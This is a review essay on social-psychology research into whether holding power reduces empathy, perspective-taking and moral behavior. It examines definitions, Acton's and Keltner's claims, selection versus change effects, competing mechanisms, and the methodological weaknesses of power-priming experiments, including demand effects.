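# Effects of holding power on empathy, perspective-taking and moral behavior

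## What it means to say that power corrupts

Since at least the early 1970s, social psychologists have asked whether power over other people changes the person who has it. The best-known answer is that power makes people worse at seeing other viewpoints, less moved by suffering and readier to break rules. This worry is much older than the experiments. It matters for how companies promote managers, how constitutions limit presidents, and AI-enabled rule, in which AI systems would replace the officials, soldiers and workers that rulers have always needed. But "power" and "corrupt" each have several meanings, and writers on the subject often report a finding about one meaning as if it were about another.

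### Power, status and social class

Most psychologists who study power define it by what a person controls. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organizations, defines it as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". "Asymmetric" means that one side is more dependent than the other. "Valued" means that the resource matters to someone, so a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want a place. The resources can also be unpleasant, such as punishments and bad shifts. Power shrinks if the weaker side can get the same thing elsewhere. A person can have power without using it, because others still depend on them.

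Status is the respect or admiration that other people give a person, whereas power depends on what the person controls. *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (Tost, 2015) gives the example of two teammates, Pat and Sandy. Pat has high status and tells Sandy to do something that Sandy would rather not do. If Sandy wants Pat's approval, or the team's, then Pat's status works as power, because Pat controls something that Sandy wants. If Sandy cares about neither, Pat has status but no power. Conversely, a landlord whom every tenant despises has power without status if the town has no spare housing.

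Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, argue that defining power as control over resources is too narrow, because a charismatic leader can move followers without paying or punishing anyone. They prefer to define power as the discretion and means to enforce one's will over others. Tost replies that charm and argument can persuade people, but that making them comply when persuasion has failed always depends on controlling something they want or fear. A ruler with prisons and a payroll has power under both definitions, so the choice between them matters little to the debate about corruption.

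Distinguishing power from status is important because the two may have opposite effects on behavior. NYU Stern summarizes experiments by Blader and Chen in which participants took on roles with differing amounts of power and status. Those with a heightened sense of power treated others less fairly, while those with a heightened sense of status treated them more fairly. The Kellogg School (2011) describes a study by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky in which people in roles with power but little status tended to demean others. If both results hold, a study that groups respected leaders and despised petty officials together as "the powerful" will obscure a real difference in how they treat others.

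Social class, a person's standing by income, education and occupation, is different from power. A retired heir with no employees has high social class but little power over anyone, while a badly paid night guard in a jail has considerable power over the prisoners. Researchers often study class alongside power, and popular accounts treat the two as the same. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the best-known proponent of the modern claim, conflated them in a radio interview, Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power*. He described students who hid near a pedestrian crossing and recorded which cars failed to stop for a person waiting to cross. None of the drivers of the cheapest cars drove through, compared with 46.2 percent of the drivers of expensive ones. The result may be sound, but the price of a car is a sign of wealth, and the students did not know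 whether any of the drivers had power over other people.

Holding power also differs from feeling powerful. Tost points out that some people in commanding positions feel powerless, and some people feel powerful by temperament, whatever their position. Many experiments manipulate only the feeling, most often through power priming, in which participants recall a time when they had power but are given no actual power in the experiment.

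### What power is supposed to damage

"Empathy" can mean several things. Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. Empathic accuracy is how correctly someone reads another person's feelings or thoughts. Compassion, which researchers also call empathic concern, is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to help. Moral behavior is how a person acts, including whether they share, cheat, keep promises or follow rules.

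Perspective-taking, empathic accuracy, compassion and moral behavior can vary independently. Consider a factory manager who is about to close a plant. She knows that the workers have not heard yet and are still planning around next year's wages, which shows perspective-taking. She correctly sees that the foreman is frightened, which shows empathic accuracy, but she feels nothing about it. She then pays every worker the full severance that the contract requires, so of the four she lacks only compassion. A newly promoted colleague cares a great deal about his staff, but his perspective-taking has slipped. He keeps forgetting that they have not read the memos he has read, and he gives them instructions that make no sense to them. Empathic accuracy should not be treated as a virtue, since a torturer or a confidence trickster may need a lot of it.

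So it matters which of these an experiment measured. In the Hidden Brain interview, Keltner cites a study in which people read emotions from photographs of faces as evidence that the powerful lose empathy, then goes on to studies in which people divided money or took food. The photograph study measured empathic accuracy and the others measured behavior, so none of them shows whether anyone felt less for a person in distress. Participants in the photograph study were also made to feel powerful by comparing themselves with the poorest people in society, which is closer to manipulating felt social class. And all of these studies measured people for only an hour or so. Caring dispositions, the lasting tendencies to notice, feel for and act on the interests of others, could survive many hours of selfish behavior, or could weaken too slowly for any laboratory session to detect.

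### Acton's version

The classic statement of the idea is "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote it on April 5, 1887, in a private letter that survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. He was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman whose history of the papacy he had just reviewed. Acton thought Creighton had been far too gentle with the medieval popes who built the Inquisition. He rejected the principle that historians should judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong", and argued that any presumption should run against the holders of power, "increasing as the power increases".

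People who quote the line often drop "tends to", as Keltner did in the interview when he said that his experiments support Acton's old observation that power corrupts. Acton claimed only a tendency for power in general, which is compatible with many officials being decent, and made the unqualified claim only about absolute power. He also tied the amount of corruption to the amount of power, so evidence about mild, supervised, short-lived power can only partly test his claim.

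Acton was proposing a rule for how historians should judge the dead. Rulers had mostly escaped the courts, and he wrote that "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." His evidence was a list of the crimes of the great. If what he had heard was true, Elizabeth I had asked a jailer to murder Mary Stuart, and William III had ordered the destruction of a clan. Such a list cannot show what these people would have been like without power. Acton seems to have seen this problem. In the sentence between the dictum and the list, which most people who quote him leave out, he wrote that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have only influence and no authority, and that authority corrupts them further.

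### Keltner's version

Keltner calls his version the power paradox. In his 2016 article *Why Leaders Must Give Away Power in Order to Keep Influence*, he writes that people gain power through empathy, collaboration, fairness and generosity, but once they have power, success or wealth, "those very practices vanish". They then become impulsive and self-serving, which sets up their fall. Keltner and two colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2003, known as approach theory, in which power turns people toward rewards and loosens their inhibitions. He was already making the paradox argument in the magazine *Greater Good* in the winter of 2007–08, in an article later excerpted as *The Power of Kindness*, and he develops it most fully in his 2016 book, *The Power Paradox*.

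The paradox combines a claim about who rises with a claim about what happens to them afterwards, and each needs its own evidence. For the first, Keltner cites studies in which researchers recorded seventh graders' social behavior at the start of a school year and then followed their standing in the class. Bullies got some attention early on, but the curious and empathetic children did better over the longer run. In Keltner's words, those children gained "respect and esteem", which is status rather than power. The two principles that Berkeley Science Review (2017) picks out as the core of the book also shift from status to power: groups reward people who advance the common good with "status and esteem", and power leads to "empathy deficits". Kindness may well earn status while power reduces empathy, in which case these are two findings about different things and there is less of a paradox.

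Keltner's interviewer, Shankar Vedantam, raised nearly the same objection. He distinguished the influence of an admired organization from the power of someone who can take away your life or freedom, and asked whether there might be different paths to each. Keltner agreed, and said that a coercive, Machiavellian strategy works in certain contexts. *Power as Active Self*, a handbook chapter by Guinote and Chen (2018), gives a less favorable account of who gains power, reporting that people who desire to dominate are overrepresented in top positions. It adds that dominant people often cooperate and need not bully, so the disagreement with Keltner is narrower than it looks. But the first half of the paradox remains in doubt for power that rests on force.

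### Selection and change

If the powerful do care less about other people than everyone else does, the cause could be a selection effect, a change effect or both. In a selection effect, the powerful differ because of who seeks power or who wins it. In a change effect, they differ because holding power altered them. Selection calls for better choice of leaders, while change calls for limits on office or shorter terms. According to Sturm and Antonakis, Plato wanted to keep anyone who sought power as an end out of office, because such people would be easily corrupted. They also criticize much of the research in real organizations for failing to rule out selection.

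A hypothetical firm illustrates why the problem is hard. It has 100 employees, ten of whom are bosses. Everyone takes a compassion test scored from 0 to 100. The bosses average 50 and the other ninety average 60. If we assume that the ninety averaged 60 all along, at least four histories could have produced the ten-point gap.

| What happened | Bosses' average before promotion | Bosses' average now | Effect of power |
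|---|---|---|---|
| The firm promoted people by lot, and power made them colder | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Colder people won promotion, and power did nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Warmer people won promotion, and power made them much colder | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| Much colder people won promotion, and power made them warmer | 40 | 50 | +10 |

In every case, anyone who tests the firm today finds that the bosses score 50 and the other employees score 60. Power could have made the bosses either worse or better and still left this gap. If Keltner is right on both counts, the bosses started at 70 and have lost 20 points, twice the current gap.

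Testing the same people before and after promotion would help a good deal, but promoted people also work longer hours, earn more and get older. Random assignment avoids this problem. For example, researchers could toss a coin for each of 200 volunteers to decide who becomes a boss, with control over a partner's earnings, and who becomes a partner. The coin toss is unrelated to character, so the two groups of about 100 start with nearly the same average compassion. If the bosses then average 56 on a compassion scale and the partners 60, the difference has to come from the roles or from chance.

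In Keltner's best-known experiment, he and his colleagues brought groups of three people to the laboratory, put one of them, chosen at random, in a position of power, and had the group write university policies. Halfway through, the researchers brought in a plate of five cookies. After everyone had taken one, the person with power was more likely than the others to take a second, leaving one on the plate. Taking an extra cookie is a debatable measure of morality, but because power was assigned at random, the result cannot be explained by differences between people who gain power and people who don't.

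Random assignment leaves other questions open. A gap between bosses and partners might arise because subordination made the partners more attentive without changing the bosses, and only a comparison with a third group in neither role can settle that. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly (a demand effect), a problem that Sturm and Antonakis believe spoils much of the experimental work. Random assignment also gives power to people who might never have sought it. Guinote and Chen argue that power magnifies whatever goals and traits are active in a person at the time. If so, the average effect of power on volunteers is a poor guide to its effect on people who compete to gain it.

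### Reading the numbers

In the invented experiment with 200 volunteers, bosses scored an average of four points lower than their partners. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much scores vary from person to person, so researchers usually divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread. The result is called the effect size. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.4, which means a randomly chosen partner would score higher than a randomly chosen boss about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

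Another 200 volunteers would give a slightly different result, and the confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. This experiment alone can't show whether the true effect is trivial or large.

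A replication repeats the study with new people. Suppose another team does this with 1,000 bosses and 1,000 partners and finds a difference of one point, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.9. The effect is in the same direction as in the original study but less than half as large.

The first result could have come out so much bigger through luck, or through flexibility in which results the team chose to report. If the team also measured empathic accuracy, perspective-taking, sharing and cheating, it had five chances to find something. Even if power had no effect on any of the five, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 23 percent, treating them as independent. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data that names the measure, the number of participants and the analysis.

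Publication bias distorts a whole literature. Suppose the true effect is one point and many laboratories run the study with only 20 people in each role. With so few people, a difference has to reach about 6.4 points before researchers can distinguish it from zero by the usual standard. If journals publish only studies that find differences that large, every published study that agrees with the theory will overstate the effect more than sixfold, even if no one cheated.

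A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the two experiments above, the larger gets ten times the weight of the smaller, so the pooled estimate is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple average. But pooling doesn't recover unpublished studies. A meta-analysis of the published studies with 20 people in each role would estimate the effect at more than six points, with a narrow and misleading confidence interval.

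## Why power might change how people treat others

Randomly assigning people to positions of power can show that power changed their behavior, but not how it did so. Researchers need to understand how in order to extrapolate from a short experiment to years of real power. For example, courts and elections should help if powerful people treat others worse because they are free from punishment, but may help much less if the cause is that they no longer need other people.

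### Kipnis's managers

In "Does Power Corrupt?" (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students manage workers at a distance in a simulated company. Half had formal powers, such as giving raises, docking pay and transferring workers, while the other half could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, summarizes the results. Managers with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 (16 percent). They also rated their workers lower than the other managers did. When asked, 35 percent of them said they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 percent of the managers without formal powers.

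Kipnis's explanation is that using power changes how managers account for workers' effort. When a manager offers a raise and output goes up, she concludes that the raise caused it. She gives the worker no credit because he seems to make an effort only when paid or threatened, so she comes to think less of him and sees no reason to have coffee with him. The managers' own explanations fit this account. Those without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to his own motivation, while those with powers tended to attribute it to something external, such as pay.

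If Kipnis is right, using strong means of influence, rather than merely having them, lowers managers' opinions of their staff. A manager who could fire people but relies on persuasion should think as highly of her staff as a manager without that power. There is some support for this, since the managers with powers who tried most often to influence a worker also rated him lowest. But the low opinion could have come first, because a manager who already thinks a worker is poor has more reason to intervene. A better test would give every manager the same powers and randomly choose which of them may use those powers. If managers who never used their powers devalued their workers just as much, then using power would not explain the devaluation.

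The experiment is also very small. All 198 attempts came from 14 people, and about 5 of 14 people in one group were willing to meet the worker, compared with 11 of 14 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The managers without powers could use only persuasion, so the contrast in methods shows little more than that people use the methods available to them. Kipnis also found no difference in self-esteem between the two groups, which counts slightly against a theory in which managers take credit for other people's work.

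MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked experts in the field, but found none. When he tried to replicate it himself, seven participants supervised fictitious workers by email, and he had fixed the workers' output in advance. He reports that managers with formal powers used them in only one of 12 attempts and suggests that norms of management have changed since 1972. However, he counted only threats of punishment. All four managers with powers offered their workers a raise, which was one of those powers, so they did not obviously behave differently from Kipnis's students. He found no clear difference in how managers with and without powers rated their workers, but seven participants are too few to draw much from that result.

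### More reward and less restraint

Most research since 2003 has worked from the approach/inhibition theory of Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. In this theory, powerful people have plenty of money, praise and opportunity within reach, and few people can punish them. These conditions activate the behavioral approach system, which drives people to go after what they want. Powerful people therefore notice rewards more, feel better, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People without power live among threats, which activate a separate inhibition system that interrupts what they are doing and makes them watchful and anxious.

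In the theory's last step, these changes affect how people treat others. Someone looking for rewards may start to see others in terms of what they can provide, and someone who no longer fears punishment may stop being careful with them. The three psychologists also expected powerless people to make a habit of paying attention to others' interests, because they need to do so to stay out of trouble.

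In October 2025, *Psychological Bulletin* published the first large test of the whole theory, a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* pooled 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. It tested whether power goes with more attention to rewards, automatic thinking, positive emotion and disinhibited behavior, and with less attention to threats, controlled thinking, negative emotion and inhibited behavior. Sabey and his colleagues concluded that the theory is "well-supported". The associations were larger on the approach side than on the inhibition side. Power was linked to behavior indirectly, through attention, thinking and emotion, and emotion accounted for most of the link.

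How strongly these results support a causal claim depends on the studies included. The abstract describes the results as associations. It gives no separate figures for experiments and surveys, or for observed behavior and self-reports, and no estimate corrected for publication bias. These are serious gaps in this field. Researchers often measure power with a questionnaire about how powerful people feel, and a cheerful person may report feeling both happy and powerful even if neither feeling caused the other. The finding about emotion needs even more caution. Experimenters can randomly assign power but not the mood that follows, and people whose mood improves may differ in other ways from people whose mood doesn't.

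Even if the meta-analysis is right about everything it tested, it does not show that power reduces empathy, because none of its eight outcomes is compassion, perspective-taking or empathic accuracy. Disinhibited behavior can be kind or cruel. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account of the study from Sabey's own university, the review found that people with power are more likely to help others and to speak up, but it also linked power to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. The argument that approach motivation reduces empathy also assumes that pursuing rewards leaves people less attention for those who are suffering, which requires separate evidence.

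A separate meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), found no sign that temporary power, the kind created in experiments, causes a large average drop in prosocial behavior such as helping and sharing. Across 105 results, after adjusting for the proportion of women in each sample, the estimated effect was −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.28 to 0.10. That range is compatible with a modest reduction, no effect or a slight increase.

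Real positions may also restrain people in a way that feeling powerful does not. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 effects from 154 papers and separated the power that people objectively hold, such as a chief executive's, from how powerful they feel. Holding power made people feel powerful, and that feeling was linked to bolder and less inhibited behavior. But holding power was also directly linked to more inhibited behavior. The feeling explained behavior better than the position did. If this is right, experiments that create only the feeling will tend to miss this restraint and overstate how uninhibited real officeholders are.

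### Depending on people less

The psychologist Susan Fiske proposed in 1993 that people give less attention to those whose outcomes they control, because attention is limited and people direct it where they need it. For example, an assistant whose promotion depends on a moody boss will learn to read the boss's moods, while the boss can manage without learning to read the assistant's.

In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith extend the idea from attention to relationships in general. They argue that the stronger side depends less on the weaker side and therefore feels more distant than the weaker side does. A person who feels distant is harder to influence, spends less effort working out what others think and feel, and responds less to them. Distance also makes thinking more abstract, so that a minister thinks about "the unemployed" while a caseworker thinks about a woman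 with two children and a broken boiler.

Of the accounts psychologists have offered, social distance theory bears most directly on empathy, and it predicts neglect more than cruelty. Researchers could test it within a single workplace. A surgeon who can operate only with one particular nurse should be better at understanding what she thinks and feels than at understanding the nurses he can easily replace, although he outranks them all. If dependence made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

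In *Power Increases Social Distance*, Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) observed that many researchers had used social distance to explain the effects of power, but few had tested directly whether power produces it. They ran five experiments and reported that it does.

Power does not always make people worse at seeing others as individuals. In Overbeck and Park's *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (2001), participants exchanged emails in a role play where those in the high-power role decided outcomes for those in the low-power role. In two studies, the powerful participants were better at telling the others apart as individuals. MacLellan describes a version in which participants playing professors remembered more about the exchange than those playing students. In a third study, this advantage weakened when an added task directed the powerful participants' responsibility toward the organization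 instead of the people in it. On this evidence, what powerful people feel responsible for matters as well as whom they need.

Tost argues for a rival theory, in which feeling powerful tends to make people feel responsible too, and so more responsive to other people's views and needs. She suspects that the usual laboratory methods hide this effect. She quotes Overbeck's complaint that social psychologists describe powerful people "as if there were no constraints or obligations on those people". The complaint is fair about managers, who are constrained by bosses, contracts and colleagues.

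Threats can also make powerful people more attentive to others. *On keeping your enemies close* (2012) found that powerful leaders sought to be near a group member who threatened their position, but not near a neutral one, and that a wish to monitor the threatening person helped explain this. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), a review of the field, reports that people whose power is unstable or seems unfair become more vigilant toward others' emotions and assert their power more harshly. This fits Fiske's principle, because a leader who fears a rival has a reason to watch him. But a leader's attention may not reflect concern for others, since insecurity can make the leader both more attentive and more punitive.

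A paper by another group, *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, argues that power over other people is associated with antisocial tendencies but personal control over one's own life is not. People with a lot of personal control presumably depend little on others, so if independence by itself made people callous, one would expect them to show antisocial tendencies too.

### Pursuing the same goals harder

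Guinote thinks approach/inhibition theory overstates how much powerful people seek pleasure. Two findings don't fit the idea that power simply makes its holder take whatever reward is available. In a study she describes, monkeys that lived alone had similar levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that sustains effort toward a goal. After researchers housed them in groups and a hierarchy formed, the dominant monkeys had more dopamine than the subordinates, but they took less cocaine when the animals could give it to themselves. Some evidence also suggests that people in power prefer to wait for a larger sum of money instead of taking a smaller one immediately.

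Her alternative, from her chapter with Chen, is that power magnifies a person's active goals. Power gives people energy and confidence, which narrow their attention to the goal in front of them, so they pursue it and neglect the rest. Some of these goals come from the situation. In one experiment that Guinote cites, people with power acted more generously than others in a task that called for generosity and more selfishly in a task that highlighted personal gain. In another, hungry participants with power ate more at a tasting than hungry participants without it. Other goals come from character. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), for example, found that feeling powerful went with more self-interest only in people with a weak moral identity.

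People often say something similar, that power reveals character. Taken literally, this means that power removes obstacles and leaves the person unchanged. Guinote disagrees, arguing that power changes motivation and thinking so that a person pursues the same goal harder. Sabey interprets his own results similarly and compares power to caffeine. In both accounts the person's values stay the same, so the effect on others depends on whether the person was already kind.

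Even a narrow focus on a good goal can hurt people who are not part of it. In a study that Guinote describes, students who made decisions affecting other students were worse than a control group at predicting when they would finish their coursework, because they concentrated on the task and overlooked possible obstacles. A health minister determined to eradicate malaria could similarly overlook a village. A powerful role can also bring its own goals. When researchers asked managers in 15 countries about their priorities, growing the business came first and keeping it going came second. A person who takes office to help the poor may end up spending the working day on a budget, a party and rivals.

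The amplification account would be wrong if power pushed everyone in the same direction regardless of what they wanted beforehand. Guinote reports one result that looks like this. Five-year-olds in a high-ranking position gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking children did, even when the experimenters had created the ranks. She could reply that most five-year-olds want to keep their stickers and that high rank let them act on it. That may be correct, but anyone can defend the theory against any result by inferring people's goals from the behavior those goals are supposed to explain. A fair test therefore has to measure people's goals before giving them power.

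### Ambition that feels like altruism

In a blog post, "Why Does Power Corrupt?", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, proposed an account in which a person's motives do change and nobody can foresee the change. *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later LessWrong discussion thread, dates the post to October 14, 2008.

Yudkowsky imagines an ancestor who wins power and uses it to take several wives and a larger share of the meat for his children. He leaves more descendants than a leader who takes nothing. But nobody will help a man gain power if he announces this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Over many generations, the most successful men would have been those who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and the tribe needed new leadership, and who discovered how much they enjoyed the privileges only after winning. In this account, the young revolutionary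 is sincere about his intentions because he has no access to the part of his psychology that will respond to power once he has it.

Yudkowsky's account and Guinote's disagree about sincere idealists. If power amplifies existing goals, as Guinote argues, a revolutionary who truly wants to help the poor should help them more energetically after he wins. If Yudkowsky is right, the revolutionary's sincerity beforehand is weak evidence about what he will do, because someone who was going to change after gaining power would also be sincere beforehand. Researchers could in principle compare the two accounts by measuring idealists' motives before they took office and again several years later.

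The evolutionary explanation works only if our ancestors could win power and exploit it. Yudkowsky concedes that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian and that their members resist anyone who rises too far above the rest. Guinote cites a review of ethnographic accounts which found that small hunting and gathering societies did have power structures, for keeping the peace and performing rituals, but this does not establish whether the people in charge could take much for themselves. Yudkowsky's most direct evidence is introspective. He describes a rush of pleasure when he realized he could publish a one-sided account of a journalist who had written unfairly about him. The pleasure may have come from power, but revenge would explain it equally well. He also thinks people can resist the temptation to abuse power, as he did then.

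A simpler explanation in the LessWrong thread is that power corrupts people through ordinary learning. An official takes a bribe, enjoys the money and is more likely to take the next one. Corruption of this kind should develop gradually and only in people who get away with it, whereas an evolved response to power should appear as soon as someone has power or can imagine having it. Another explanation in the thread is that yes-men tell a ruler all his ideas are good. He could then do great harm while still caring about his people and believing he was helping them.

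### Predictions for a ruler who needs nobody

No experiment has put anyone in the position of a ruler who cannot lose power and does not need other people's cooperation, so the predictions below extend each account well beyond the evidence for it.

| Account | What drives the change | Prediction for a secure ruler who depends on nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Kipnis's chain | Using strong means on people and taking credit for the result | He looks down on the people he compels and avoids them. If he needs no work from them, he has less reason to compel them, and the chain may never start. |
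| Approach/inhibition theory | Plentiful rewards and little threat | He is confident, cheerful and unrestrained. The theory does not settle whether he is kind or cruel. |
| Social distance theory | Depending on others less than they depend on him | He feels as distant from his subjects as anyone can and makes little effort to understand them. With no rivals to fear, he loses that reason to watch people as well. |
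| Responsibility (Tost) | Feeling responsible for others | He stays responsive to his subjects' needs for as long as he feels responsible for them. |
| Amplified goals | The goals he brings and those the role gives him | A caring ruler does more good and a cruel one more harm. Both may overlook people who have no part in their plans. |
| Evolved change of motive | Winning power | His concern for others weakens after he wins, even if it was sincere, unless he recognizes the temptation and resists it. |
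| Ordinary learning | Repeated reward for selfish acts | He becomes more selfish over the years, because selfish acts pay and nobody punishes them. |

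## How experiments give people power, and whether the methods work

Most of the experimental evidence on these accounts comes from sessions of an hour or less. Researchers commonly use five methods to give participants power, or a sense of it, in that time. They ask participants to recall a time when they had power, solve a word puzzle, hold a pose, take a role such as boss, or control something that other participants want. The first three methods are meant only to make people feel powerful, while a role may or may not come with real control.

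### What participants do

*From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) introduced the recall task, in which some participants write about a time they had power over someone else. The usual instructions define power as controlling whether another person gets something they want, or being in a position to evaluate them. A participant might describe the summer she ran the evening shift at a restaurant. Other participants write about a time when someone had power over them, or about something ordinary from the day before. Everyone then does the task the researchers want to study. In one of the 2003 experiments, an annoying fan blew on the participants, and those who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about it.

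Recall tasks cost little to run and work online, which helps explain why they are common. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments in which 54 percent of the power manipulations used priming. They count acting out or imagining a role as priming, along with recall tasks.

Recall experiments can show that thinking about their own power changes what people do next, but not how having power affects them. Researchers also can't control which memory people choose, so one person may write about firing an employee and another about babysitting a nephew. If an experiment compares memories of power only with memories of powerlessness, it can't show which of the two caused a difference in behavior.

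Word tasks are a less direct method, meant to bring the idea of power to mind without asking participants about their own lives. Participants fill in the missing letters of fragments such as CONT_OLL_NG, while a comparison group completes neutral words. But someone who has just spelled out "controlling" may think of a controlling father as easily as of herself, so word tasks provide very little evidence about the effects of holding power.

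In posture experiments, some participants take up a lot of space for a minute or more, for example by leaning back with their feet on a desk and their hands behind their heads, while others sit hunched with their arms folded. Any effect could come from comfort, embarrassment or physical effort. Also, nobody else in the room depends on the person posing.

Role experiments come closer to ordinary life. A researcher makes one participant the manager and another the subordinate, and the manager assigns tasks or grades the work. Researchers can then watch how people treat someone below them, which they can't do with a memory task. However, Khademi and colleagues point out that the manager's decisions often have no consequences for anyone. Participants have also seen many bosses, in life and in films, so a manager who orders his subordinate around may be acting the way he thinks a boss acts.

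Researchers can give one participant control over other people's money without giving that person a title, which avoids suggesting how someone in the role should behave. This creates power in the standard sense, though usually over small sums, among strangers, and for one afternoon.

### How many participants guess the hypothesis

Recall is especially open to demand effects. A participant who writes about having power over someone and then answers a question about taking risks may guess that the researchers expect power to make people bolder. Khademi and her colleagues at the University of Lausanne ran an online experiment with 1,632 participants to measure how often this happens.

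Some participants did the recall task, writing about having power over someone or about someone having power over them. The rest joined groups of seven, in which an allocator divided five lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched. Each ticket had a one in ten chance of paying a dollar. Allocators could not keep any tickets and earned the same flat fee as observers, so having power did not earn them more money. The instructions never mentioned power. In a pretest, the ticket method made people feel at least as powerful as the recall task did. Allocators rated their feeling of power at 5.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.08 for people who recalled having power.

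Half the participants in each arm then rated how powerful they felt before going on. Researchers often ask this question, called a manipulation check, at this point to confirm that the priming has worked.

Everyone then completed three measures of risk-taking. In one, they rated their own willingness to take risks from 1 to 7. In another, they pumped up ten virtual balloons, earning a point for each pump but losing the round's points if the balloon burst, with 100 points worth a dollar. In the third, they made a series of choices between a lottery with an even chance of paying $7 and a guaranteed sum that grew with each choice. Participants who took more risk than they wanted in the balloon or lottery task, just to please the researchers, could lose money, but they could adjust their self-rating for the same reason without losing any.

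Finally, participants guessed what the study was about, first in their own words and then by choosing from 18 options, with a ten-cent bonus for the right one.

| Source of power | Rated their own power first? | Identified the hypothesis with the help of the list | Came up with it in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tickets | No | 7% | 0.5% |
| Control over tickets | Yes | 32% | 5% |
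| Recall | No | 33% | 10% |
| Recall | Yes | 46% | 12% |

The list probably overstates how many people had thought of the hypothesis during the study, since they were prompted and paid to think about it. The open question probably understates it, because nothing encouraged people to write down a half-formed suspicion. On both measures, people identified the hypothesis most often when a manipulation check followed the recall task. Experience with such studies was only part of the reason, since a quarter of the people in the recall arm had seen similar tasks before, but 37 percent of the newcomers still identified the hypothesis when given the list.

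Power had very little effect on risk-taking. When all the methods were pooled, powerful participants rated their willingness to take risks 0.17 points higher, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Power had no detectable effect on the balloon task or the lottery. Even the self-reported difference is weak evidence, because with three outcomes, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in nine.

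If demand effects caused the self-report difference, it should have been larger where more people guessed the hypothesis. It was 0.05 points among people who controlled tickets and had no manipulation check, and between 0.18 and 0.25 in the other three conditions. That is the predicted pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the four conditions differ. The experiment shows that many participants guessed the hypothesis from the recall task, but not that they acted on the guess.

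Khademi and colleagues reply that people who guess a hypothesis may also resist it, which would hide a demand effect. They argue that researchers who use recall tasks can therefore never be sure what they have measured. This is a good reason to use a cleaner method in new experiments, but it isn't enough to work out how far to discount the old ones.

The ticket method has weaknesses too. The five tickets together were worth fifty cents on average, so the lack of an effect on risk-taking in this experiment may mean either that power does not make people bolder or that control over fifty cents is too little power to matter. The allocators also knew only the receivers' sex and approximate age. Because allocators couldn't keep anything, they had no chance to be greedy. Studies of corruption have to add that temptation, as Bendahan and colleagues did in 2015 by letting leaders take money at their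 followers' expense.

### The case for the recall task

Adam Galinsky, Derek Rucker and Joe Magee, who have done much of the best-known work with recall, present structural, experiential, semantic and physical manipulations in their handbook chapter *Power* (2015) as different ways to produce the same psychological state, a subjective sense of power, which then affects thought and behavior. If they are right, researchers can use a memory or a job title interchangeably, and agreement between methods is evidence that a finding does not depend on the quirks of any one method.

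Some of their papers combine methods. In *From Power to Action*, people with structural power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack, and people who merely recalled having power were more likely to move or turn off the fan blowing on them. The fan result answers the demand objection well, since few participants would suspect that the fan was part of the study. *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, by Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, used recall, word tasks and roles across five experiments on whether power protects people from outside influence.

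But taking a card and dealing with a fan are different outcomes. Testing the same outcome with both recall and real control would give stronger evidence. Khademi and colleagues did this for risk, and neither method had a detectable effect on choices with money at stake. Agreement between methods also doesn't protect against publication bias, which can inflate the results of every method at once.

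Lammers, Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky answered the demand objection directly in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017). They asked 202 Americans to describe either two or eight experiences of having power or of lacking it. Describing eight is hard, and the people who attempted it spent more than twice as long and wrote more than twice as much, so they had more opportunity to notice that the study was about power. If demand explained the results, this group should have shown the larger effect. Instead, those who described eight experiences of power were about as confident as those who described eight of powerlessness (4.76 and 4.62 on a seven-point scale). Among people who described only two, the gap was much wider (5.26 and 4.09).

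This is a reasonable argument against Sturm and Antonakis's worry that demand explains everything, but it is less effective against the view that demand explains some of the effect. Someone who struggles to find an eighth example may conclude that she isn't very powerful after all, and that honest conclusion could cancel out any wish to please the researchers. Lammers and colleagues also did not ask participants what they thought the study was testing, and the outcome was a self-rating of confidence, the kind of measure that demand affects most easily.

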